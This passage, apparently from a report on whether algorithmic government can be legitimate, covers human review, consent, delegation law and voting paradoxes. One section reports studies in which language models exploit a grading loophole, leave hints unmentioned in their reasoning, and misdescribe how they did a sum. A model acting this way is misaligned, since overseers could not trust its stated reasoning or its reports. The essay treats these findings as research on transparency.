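The most familiar safeguard is human review. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine made alone. The scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz wanted to add notice that an algorithm had targeted someone, a hearing at which that person could examine the evidence and the system's logic, and an appeal to an impartial judge. Reviewers are badly placed to question a system they can't interpret, so a law could require interpretable systems. Danaher objects that such a law might sacrifice some accuracy and would be hard to impose once opaque systems were in general use. Even if a system were interpretable,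 most citizens and judges would need experts to explain it and would rarely feel able to contradict them. Review would then shift power from the algorithms to the experts who understand them. Experiments also suggest that human reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes.

The second proposal is to improve people's minds with drugs or implants so that they can process more information and are less swayed by distorting emotions. Danaher suggested this himself in 2013 as a way to make public decisions more legitimate. He now argues that it would at most bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, who also can't follow a system that combines billions of pieces of data. He sees some promise in pairing enhancement with human review. If the law allowed only systems that very able people could understand, and enhancement made everyone that able, citizens wouldn't need to defer to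 experts. But the technology doesn't exist in the necessary form, the rich might get it first, and people would still have to learn how the systems work.

Some campaigners want citizens to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, a practice called sousveillance. Steve Mann, its best-known advocate, says that people with wearable cameras can bring full documentary evidence to a dispute with officials. This could help someone mistreated by a police officer. But Danaher points out that a camera only collects data. A recording of a clerk reading out a computer's decision doesn't reveal the basis for it.

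His last proposal is to give everyone algorithms of their own. In one version, each person has a private AI assistant that explains the systems that affect them. Danaher wrote this in 2016, and millions of people now have something like it, since a resident can give the flood plan to a language model and ask what is wrong with it. Two of his objections still apply. Governments and large companies have the most data, so they benefit most from algorithms that analyse it. Ordinary people also depend on others to build their assistants.

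He also worries that people would simply defer to the assistant, and takes chess as a warning. At the time, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but a top player could be a worse partner than a weaker one because top players were too inclined to overrule the machine. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner probably adds very little.

Some philosophers think that a tool can literally become part of its user's mind, as a notebook might become part of someone's memory. If so, an assistant's understanding might count as its user's own. Danaher answers that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that people who use a calculator don't consciously follow its steps. This seems right, since a resident who can only repeat what her assistant told her about the flood plan is in much the same position as one who repeats what the council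 told her. But she is better off if she can question the assistant until she understands the reasons herself, and Danaher underrates that possibility.

The more extreme version would join people's minds to the machines, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones. Danaher calls the idea fanciful. He adds that people might have to merge with the whole network of systems, and so with each other, to understand it. It is unclear whether they would still be separate individuals afterward, even though the demand for understanding was supposed to protect individuals.

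### Does opacity matter in itself?

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher oversimplifies the connection between opacity and illegitimacy. Opacity can make a government less legitimate, but only by leading to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. For example, if a welfare office can't explain why it stopped a payment, the claimant is wronged because she can't mount a proper appeal. The software that controls the city's water pumps may be just as hard to understand without wronging anyone.

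Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way. A minister can owe citizens an answer, but it is doubtful whether a machine can owe anybody anything. The standards that philosophers use to judge human governments would therefore apply to algorithms with less force. He concludes only that people who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate need a different argument.

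Volkov's point about rights and duties is persuasive, and it helps explain why opacity is more troubling in a welfare office than in a pumping station. The rest of his argument is less convincing, at least for the systems governments use now. A council that installs software still owes residents whatever explanations it owed them before, just as it would if it hired a contractor. His argument is stronger if no person remains in charge, but even then residents could reasonably object to a ruler that owed them nothing.

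In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari make the duties of officials more precise. They argue that officials and judges get their power from democratic lawmakers, so their decisions are legitimate only if they serve the lawmakers' ends and rest on reasons that fit those ends and are accessible to the public. A model can therefore be accurate without its decisions being legitimate. Suppose a law gives housing to people in urgent need, and a model finds that applicants who fill in the form at night usually turn out to be in urgent need. The model might allocate the housing well, but applying at night isn't a reason for housing someone under that law.

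They don't rule out the use of machine learning by public bodies. They would look at whether it replaces decisions that used to have accessible reasons, and whether the surrounding institutions still require someone to give reasons. By that standard, replacing a city's random draw for restaurant inspections with an opaque model is less serious than replacing a judge's written ruling with one.

Lazar bases a duty to explain on a similar requirement of publicity. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a notice about his paper, summarises this as the requirement that governing power be something people can widely know about and, if need be, challenge. In the paper, Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and have the authority to do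 so. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions and the computer systems they rely on.

This duty is owed to the whole community as well as to the person a decision affects. If an algorithm denies Ann a flood grant, she may want to know what she could change in her next application. Her neighbours need different information, such as whether the system treats similar streets alike and who chose its objective. An office could send every applicant a helpful letter and still leave the public unable to judge the system as a whole.

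Lazar's requirement is easier to meet than Danaher's because not every citizen has to understand the system. Journalists, auditors and opposition politicians can examine it and argue about it in public. Citizens still rely on experts, but they can hear experts disagree, which they can't do if only the people who run a system understand it.

Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) warns that the Swedish state's use of algorithms has already made it impossible in some cases for the press, the courts and the ombudsmen to scrutinise public power. In 2020 the city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools. It measured distances in a straight line, ignoring the wide river that divides the city, so it gave many children long journeys. When Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and parent there, went to court, the judges left her to prove that the system was unlawful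 without seeing its code. Any parent could have understood the mistake, so the obstacles in this case were secrecy and the court's approach to evidence.

### Are a machine's stated reasons its real ones?

Language models appear to make it easy to give the public reasons, because they can explain almost anything in ordinary words, including their own decisions. Many now write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. If chains of thought were faithful, the public could read the reasons for a decision in more detail than any minister provides.

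Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models exploited the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

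In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models questions such as whether X was larger than Y, and then whether Y was larger than X. Models sometimes said yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04 per cent.

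In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The answer, 95, was correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

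Explanations seem more reliable when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. A model can use a hint about option A without mentioning it, because using the hint takes hardly any thought. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), told models to follow rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this less than 3 per cent of the time in its reasoning, compared with about 62 per cent in its final answers. A model that can't easily control its reasoning will struggle to falsify it. But newer models may behave differently, and citizens would usually see only the final explanation,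 which models control much better.

People also give false explanations sincerely. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. It would be unfair to demand perfect explanations from a machine when a planning officer's are imperfect too.

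The real cause of a decision sometimes doesn't matter. A mathematical proof is valid whatever made its author think of it, and residents can check a claim that the harbour wall would protect 300 homes without knowing how the system came to make it. But often there are good reasons for several different decisions. If the cases for the harbour and the hospital are equally good, a system that favours the harbour because its developer owns land there could write a report that presents only the case for the harbour and contains no false statements.

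Residents who suspected this would need to test the system as well as read its reasons. An auditor could run it again, changing only who owns the land. If the system then placed the wall at the hospital, its report had left out something that affected the decision. An auditor could not test a human planner as reliably, because she would remember her first answer.

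## Can citizens authorise an algorithm? Consent, law and public opinion

Even if a system had an excellent record and an auditor had shown that its reports were honest, residents could still ask who gave it permission to decide anything. They have much less to complain about if they gave that permission themselves. Stone and Mittelstadt examine how people might authorise a system, whether by consenting individually, by sharing reasons for it that nobody reasonable could reject, or by voting. They expect different methods to suit different systems, so they don't look for a single correct one.

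### Consent, and reasons everyone could accept

In private life, people usually give others power over them by consenting, as when a patient agrees to an operation. Consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automated systems often meet neither condition. Many people don't know that an algorithm is making decisions about them, so they can't consent to it. Even people who do know may be unable to follow a model that combines millions of factors. To give informed consent, they would also need to know what data went into the model and how officials use its output.

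Better notices and explanations could solve part of this problem, but consent is voluntary only if people have a reasonable alternative. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and if every bank uses an algorithm, borrowers can't avoid one. For some families, the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would most often be under a power they hadn't freely accepted. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can make a system legitimate if people can easily do without it, but not if it decides about bail or medical care.

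John Locke thought that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea. The city also can't build a flood wall only for the people who agree to it, so requiring everyone's consent would give each resident a veto. Suppose 1,000 residents decide independently, and each is 99 per cent likely to accept the plan. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

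Public reason avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to actually agree. Estlund and Danaher apply it to political decisions in general. John Rawls, who made the idea famous, required it only for what he called constitutional essentials, such as equal voting rights and freedom of speech. He thought shared reasons could settle most of these questions, but not more detailed ones. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that designing an algorithm involves very detailed choices.

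A court that uses risk scores has to choose a cut-off for detention. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released. With a low cut-off, the court jails 300 people, of whom 150 would have reoffended. With a high one, it jails 120, of whom 90 would have reoffended. The low cut-off stops 60 more people from reoffending but jails 120 more people who would not have reoffended. Citizens who agree about every constitutional right can still disagree about whether that is worth it.

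Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Some systems may influence major institutions so much that they belong to the basic structure of society. Members of a small group, such as a profession, may also share enough beliefs to settle detailed questions. Public reason could therefore help a country decide whether its constitution should permit delegation to algorithms, but it will rarely determine the cut-off.

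### Authorisation by vote

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Their main objection to power is that some people decide for others who have less say, not that it restricts people's freedom, which any government does. If everyone has equal influence over the decision, this inequality disappears, even though people still disagree and the result may be bad.

Representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who would keep representatives dependent on voters through free elections, campaign promises specific enough to count as instructions, and ways to contest what representatives do in office. Rich citizens also have more influence than others in every existing democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a procedure is less legitimate the further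 it falls short of equal influence.

Most voters and legislators also know little about software. Stone and Mittelstadt compare automated systems with insurance companies. Legislators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and what discrimination is illegal, but they don't calculate anyone's premium. They could likewise set limits for algorithms and leave the technical decisions to experts.

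This division of work is sensible if the decisions left to experts really are technical. But if a council votes only to "use an algorithm to site flood walls", whoever writes the algorithm's objective will choose between protecting property and protecting homes. To authorise the plan, the council would have to vote on the objective as well as the software.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) doubts that AI creates a need for new authorisation. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that governments use AI within systems that were already coercive, or in ways that don't make coercion more pervasive. On this view, a tax office that can already legally audit anyone doesn't need another vote before it picks people with software instead of by hunch. He also objects that broad public participation in governing AI duplicates the work of existing institutions, takes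 a lot of resources, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the test is whether there is a new relation of power. Software can create one even without a vendor like Northpointe, if it lets an existing official do something different. A tax office that examined 5,000 people a year by hand may have no new legal powers when it starts scoring 30 million people every night, but the legislators who passed the law probably never considered that possibility.

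Himmelreich seems right about routine replacements, and Stone and Mittelstadt seem right about vendors and large changes of scale. In practice, their positions are close. Himmelreich wants to make public administration more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt support his suggestion of working through existing legislatures and regulators. Zimmermann and colleagues continue the dispute in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where they reject eight common arguments against democratising AI but accept that it may have drawbacks.

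### What makes a central bank acceptable

Democracies already let unelected people make important decisions. In Britain, a 1998 act of Parliament lets a committee of the Bank of England set interest rates. The government chooses the inflation target, which is now 2 per cent. The committee publishes its votes, and the governor must explain in an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. A separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can take over the decision for up to three months with Parliament's approval, and Parliament could repeal the act.

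This arrangement is tolerable because elected politicians can monitor the Bank and can take its power back. They need both abilities, because monitoring shows them when to intervene but doesn't by itself let them stop a failure. Some delegated power is harder to take back. The European Central Bank's mandate is in a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change, so voters in any one country have much less control over it.

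Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to an independent agency only if they can give it a clear objective and check its performance. He thought legislators should keep major choices about values and about who gains or loses. By this standard, a city could let an algorithm open and close its flood gates, since residents agree about the aim and can see whether the streets stay dry. It should not let an algorithm decide whether to protect the houses or the flats. Deciding where to build flood walls for an agreed purpose is an intermediate case, because it could take decades to find out whether the algorithm chose well.

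An algorithm is in some ways easier to monitor than a committee. The council can test it on thousands of hypothetical floods before appointing it, which nobody can do with a central banker. But a legislature can summon and question a banker, and one who wants to keep the job has a reason to take the questions seriously. Revoking an algorithm's power also requires someone else who can do the work.

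### American law

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress can give some of it to an agency only if it provides "an intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) ask whether agencies could pass that power on to machine-learning systems.

They see little legal difficulty if an algorithm only informs an official's own judgement, or if it decides where to send inspectors, which the law leaves to the agency anyway. Their harder cases are systems that determine the outcome, such as one that would automatically shut down a section of gas pipeline when it predicts a failure, or one that would make rules. Los Angeles already has a small example of rule-making in its traffic lights, each of which sets a rule for the drivers who reach it. A learning system controls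 the lights, and no official can really explain why a particular light turned red when it did.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that Congress could authorise such systems. Courts have accepted instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest", and a learning algorithm needs a far more precise objective. Courts are hostile to giving private companies the power to make law mainly because companies have their own interests, which algorithms lack. Officials also keep control because they specify the algorithm and can switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to a thermometer, which food inspectors can use to decide how to store fish without delegating anything to it.

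The comparison with a thermometer is too reassuring, because everyone agrees on what a thermometer should measure, while an algorithm's objective can be precise but wrong. "Minimise expected property damage" is much clearer than "act in the public interest", but legislators might still have rejected it. The company that sells the software has interests, even if the software itself may not. Coglianese and Lehr also admit that officials may be unable to supervise very fast systems in real time and may have to correct them afterwards.

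Courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Congress must also be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance, as Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. An agency would therefore find it harder to justify automating its decisions under an old, vaguely worded law. Congress still has wide power to delegate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation by six votes to three, and let a private company prepare the financial forecasts because the public commission kept the final decision.

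The Constitution also guarantees due process, so the government must follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability payments without a prior hearing, after reviewing only the paperwork. Since then, courts have weighed how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would cost. Coglianese and Lehr expect automated decisions to pass this test in most cases, though *Goldberg* might still rule them out for welfare benefits.

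Under the *Mathews* test, the right to a hearing gets weaker as the machine making the decision gets more accurate. Suppose a welfare office stops 10,000 payments a year and is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. Hearings cost $400 each and catch half the mistakes. Giving everyone a hearing would cost $4 million and prevent 250 errors, or $16,000 per error. If software reduces the error rate to 2 per cent, the same hearings would prevent only 100 errors, at $40,000 each. Courts don't calculate a price like this, but their reasoning is similar. *Goldberg* gives more weight to being heard, whatever the error rate.

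It is hard to claim that an algorithm is accurate if nobody can check it. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district, which had used a company's secret software to score their teaching. The teachers could lose their jobs over the scores and had no way to verify them.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) is more optimistic and suggests that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than human officials do. An official who dislikes a law can quietly apply it half-heartedly, which an algorithm has no motive to do. But an algorithm can follow the objective it was given and still fail to do what the legislators meant.

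Caputo asks what companies and governments could learn from administrative law if they want AI systems to help regulate other AI systems. An AI system might, for example, propose how risky a new model must be before it needs full safety testing. Congress and the courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. They limit what each agency may do, make it consider public comments, and require it to give its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. A judge can check that an agency considered the evidence without knowing whether its conclusion was correct.

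Caputo would let an AI do the research and propose the threshold, though he thinks an accountable human might still have to accept or reject it. He also hopes monitoring a model's chain of thought, or examining its internal workings, could reveal its real reasons more reliably than courts can discover an agency's. That may happen, but in Anthropic's experiments with hints and loopholes, models' chains of thought often omitted what had determined their answers.

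### European law

American law starts from the legislature's power to delegate, but European law gives rights to the person affected by the decision. Since 2018 the right that began with the 1995 directive has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It is the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The regulation therefore recognises both individual consent and authorisation by lawmakers. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision.

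The word "solely" appeared to leave a loophole for organisations that said their software only advised someone else, but the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed it in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The European judges considered who determined the result in practice as well as who had the formal power to decide, and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

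In February 2025 the same court considered the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not count as one.

Even a law passed by an elected parliament may not be enough to authorise an algorithm. Unlike Australia's Robodebt scheme, which turned out to have no lawful basis, the Dutch system SyRI had a basis in statute. It combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life, and the government did not appeal. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could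 check how it worked. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, since the authorities had used the system only in so-called problem districts.

The SyRI ruling fits Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction between who holds power and how they use it. The Dutch parliament was entitled to fight fraud and had authorised the system, but that did not make a secret method acceptable.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" uses, including systems that assess people for public benefits, score their credit, help decide asylum claims or assist judges. Developers must manage the risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December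 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

These laws cover credit scoring much better than flood planning. Deciding where to build a flood wall needn't involve personal data, so Article 22 would probably not apply, and the AI Act doesn't list such decisions among its high-risk uses. A family whose house an algorithm had left outside the wall would have to rely on ordinary planning law and the next council election.

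### What the public accepts

Legal permission doesn't guarantee that people will accept a system. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, wants regulators to make acceptance an aim in itself. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's recognition that power is rightful, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. He doesn't think good performance will produce it. He cites social media companies, which made it far easier for people to publish and organise but still faced anger over their right to set the rules of public speech.

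Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators, should write the rules for important AI systems. These institutions should explain the rules in forms that people in their country know and trust, and anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. He would let the public adopt and amend a written constitution for an AI model, and its developers would have to train the model to follow it. A company can't achieve the same thing by imitating a court. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta's power to make them.

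Most of these proposals would also help make a system legitimate in fact, but recognition alone wouldn't. Abiri himself describes experimental research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which respondents thought a policy more legitimate when it took the form of a law, even if the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts.

Polls show some support for giving AI political power, but the results depend heavily on the question. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at the university, reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51 per cent of Europeans approved, along with more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and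 31 per cent of Britons. In 2019 the university asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter approved. Opinion may have shifted, but the 2021 question also proposed cutting the number of politicians, which many people would have welcomed whoever got the seats.

More recent surveys suggest that people distinguish between tasks. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how large a role AI should play in various activities. About six in ten said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country, while most accepted at least a small role in looking for benefit fraud. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024. Seventy-two per cent said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, and about two thirds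 if there were procedures for appealing against its decisions.

Experiments can isolate the effect of human involvement better than polls can. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read about EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. Participants tended to consider the AI alone illegitimate. They rated the quality of the process and its results as highly when politicians and the AI decided together as when politicians decided alone, but thought citizens had more of a say when politicians decided alone.

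Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) varied more features in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, including the data, the mistakes and the importance of the decision. People saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when humans oversaw them, especially in serious matters such as parole and policing. This happened even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. A government could therefore gain public approval by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer doesn't correct any errors.

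That is one reason why support in a poll isn't authorisation. Another is that the 2,769 people in the IE survey had no power to commit anyone else, and most people in their countries were never asked. Respondents were also judging an imaginary AI with no stated objective, owner or limits, so their support wasn't approval of any particular system.

A referendum could come much closer to authorising an algorithm. Citizens would have equal votes and time to argue, and they could vote on a published law that named the system's objective, its powers and their end date. They would have more trouble authorising a system permanently. John Stuart Mill argued that people aren't free to sell themselves into slavery, because that would give up all later choices. A permanent transfer of power would also bind people who couldn't have authorised it because they were too young to vote or not yet born.

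### What automated representation would lose

Some people have tried to put AI into politics through elections. Supporters presented a chatbot called Alisa as a challenger to Vladimir Putin in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM with a similar aim. Albania's AI minister didn't stand for election; the prime minister gave it the title in 2025. A chatbot doesn't get tired and is hard to bribe, but Lechterman points out that answering questions and voting on bills is a small part of a politician's job. Politicians also negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people to find out what is wrong. He thinks that a more advanced AI agent might conceivably do all this, but that a chatbot would need human supervision.

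The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving every citizen a personal bot instead. Each bot would learn its owner's views from surveys and data, and the bots would then negotiate laws. A bot could represent a resident's opinions on flood walls, buses and schools separately, whereas a vote for a councillor combines them. Lechterman objects that politicians do more than process preferences, since they can develop expertise and have to compete for the approval of all their constituents. Under Hidalgo's system, people with more education and free time might train better bots.

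In the "data democracy" that the author Jamie Susskind describes, a central system would infer what people want from their travel, purchases and online searches. These data would be more frequent and detailed than votes, but what people do online often reflects impulses they would rather not have. A man who watches videos of car crashes all evening doesn't want more crashes to happen. Other preferences are sincere but hateful or based on mistakes.

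Both schemes also leave out public debate, which Lechterman considers the more fundamental loss. People often discover what they think by having to defend it. Someone who wants the last wall for her own street may change her mind at a meeting where a nurse describes evacuating a ward. A bot trained on her earlier opinions would keep bargaining for her street. A better bot might predict that she would change her mind, but she would not have heard the nurse or been able to reply.

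Lechterman then imagines an AI that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good, and treats citizens' preferences as only one kind of evidence. If democracy is valuable only for its results, he argues, people would be morally obliged to hand over power once such a system could reliably do better. Equality may not justify keeping democracy either. A king's power implies that he is superior to his subjects, but an AI wouldn't live among people as a member of a higher class. This seems right only if no group of people controls the AI, since otherwise that group would be in the king's position.

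Lechterman's remaining argument is that people have an interest in being able to see their laws as partly their own work. If a perfect machine ruled them, they might live well but feel that their society belonged to someone else. He doesn't claim to know how important this interest is, and accepts that many people might give it up for a large reduction in injustice. Existing democracies also satisfy this interest only in part. A resident whose side has lost every council election for thirty years may not feel that the council's decisions are partly her work, though she can still stand for election.

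## Who sets the goal, and how it goes wrong

A law that lets an algorithm choose among plans for flood walls has to state the algorithm's objective. The algorithm can't rank the plans without an objective, and it can't derive one from data about rivers.

Kidney transplants in the United States show how contentious an objective can be. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system of the early 2000s considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to elderly people or ignored urgent cases. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years. People disagreed about what the system should aim for, so better medical data would not have shortened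 it much.

### Three plans and three winners

In the city, three districts of equal size would gain different amounts from three flood plans. The council has scored each benefit from 0 to 10. To keep the example simple, everyone accepts the scores, and officials have all the local knowledge they need.

| Plan | Harbour | Old Town | Millside | Total | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 2 |
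| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

An algorithm that maximises the total benefit picks A, while one that maximises the benefit to whichever district gains least picks B. Utilitarians favour the first rule, and the second has support in John Rawls's argument that a society's basic institutions should work to the advantage of the worst off. The scores don't show which rule is better, so whoever writes the objective decides between A and B.

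If the council let residents vote instead of choosing a rule, the vote would not settle which plan to adopt. Harbour and Millside prefer A to B, Harbour and Old Town prefer B to C, and Old Town and Millside prefer C to A, so each plan loses to another by two districts to one. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. His jury theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that one answer is correct for everybody, and each district is already right about its own interests.

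If the council votes on two plans at a time, the order of the votes decides which plan wins. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is C against A. A chairman who controls the agenda can therefore get any plan he likes, even C, which has the lowest total and the smallest benefit for its worst-off district.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

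1. The rule works for any rankings people might have, and always produces a complete group ranking without circles.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's preferences.

Pairwise majority voting fails the first condition, as the three districts show. The council might instead give a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place. All three plans would then tie on three points. If Old Town then decides that C is worse than A, A rises to four points and B stays on three. This breaks the third condition, because the group now ranks A above B although no district has changed its mind about A and B.

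Arrow's result applies to machines as well as town halls. An AI that knew every resident's exact ranking and had unlimited computing power would still need a rule for combining them, and that rule would break at least one of Arrow's conditions.

The theorem doesn't show that democratic decisions are meaningless or that votes usually run in circles. If residents were voting only on the height of a wall, and each liked a height less the further it was from their favourite, the middle resident's favourite would never lose a majority vote. A city can also decide that a rule is worth using even though it breaks the third condition. And Arrow assumed that the rule uses only rankings, so his theorem doesn't cover rules that compare how much people gain, such as adding up the council's scores.

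Rules of that kind require someone to compare one person's gains with another's. If officials decide that a point of benefit should count double in Old Town, because its residents are poor and have no insurance, the totals become 17, 18 and 15, and B wins. The decision to count those benefits double is a moral judgement, though income figures may inform it.

Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Millside could get its favourite plan, C, by scoring it 10 and A 0, which would change the totals to 11 for A, 13 for B and 15 for C. Rankings limit this but don't end it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance or a dictator sometimes gives people a reason to misstate their preferences.

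### Goodhart's law

A council that has agreed on what it wants still has to give the algorithm something measurable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

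In the early 2000s, the British government set English hospitals a maximum waiting time for a first outpatient appointment. Bristol Eye Hospital met the target by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and cancelling more than 1,000 of them a month. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result. The waiting time for first appointments may once have been a fair guide to how well the hospital looked after its patients, but it stopped being one when managers had a reason to improve it at the expense of other care.

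Hospital targets also did some good. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in 2004. Hospitals manipulated some of these figures, but few people think the whole improvement was fake. Measuring performance can therefore still be worthwhile, even though Goodhart's law gives us reason to expect problems with targets.

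An algorithm can exploit a faulty measure more thoroughly than any manager, even though it has no job to protect. Suppose every possible flood plan would really protect 300 homes, and the forecasting model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 homes. On average, a council that picks the best-looking of ten plans will choose one that appears to protect about 315 homes. An algorithm that picks from 1,000 plans will choose one that appears to protect about 332, but the city will have gained nothing from the extra searching. The city could even end up worse off if the model is least reliable about unusual plans, because a longer search will tend to find the plans whose forecasts are most wrong.

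### Tax rates for simulated workers

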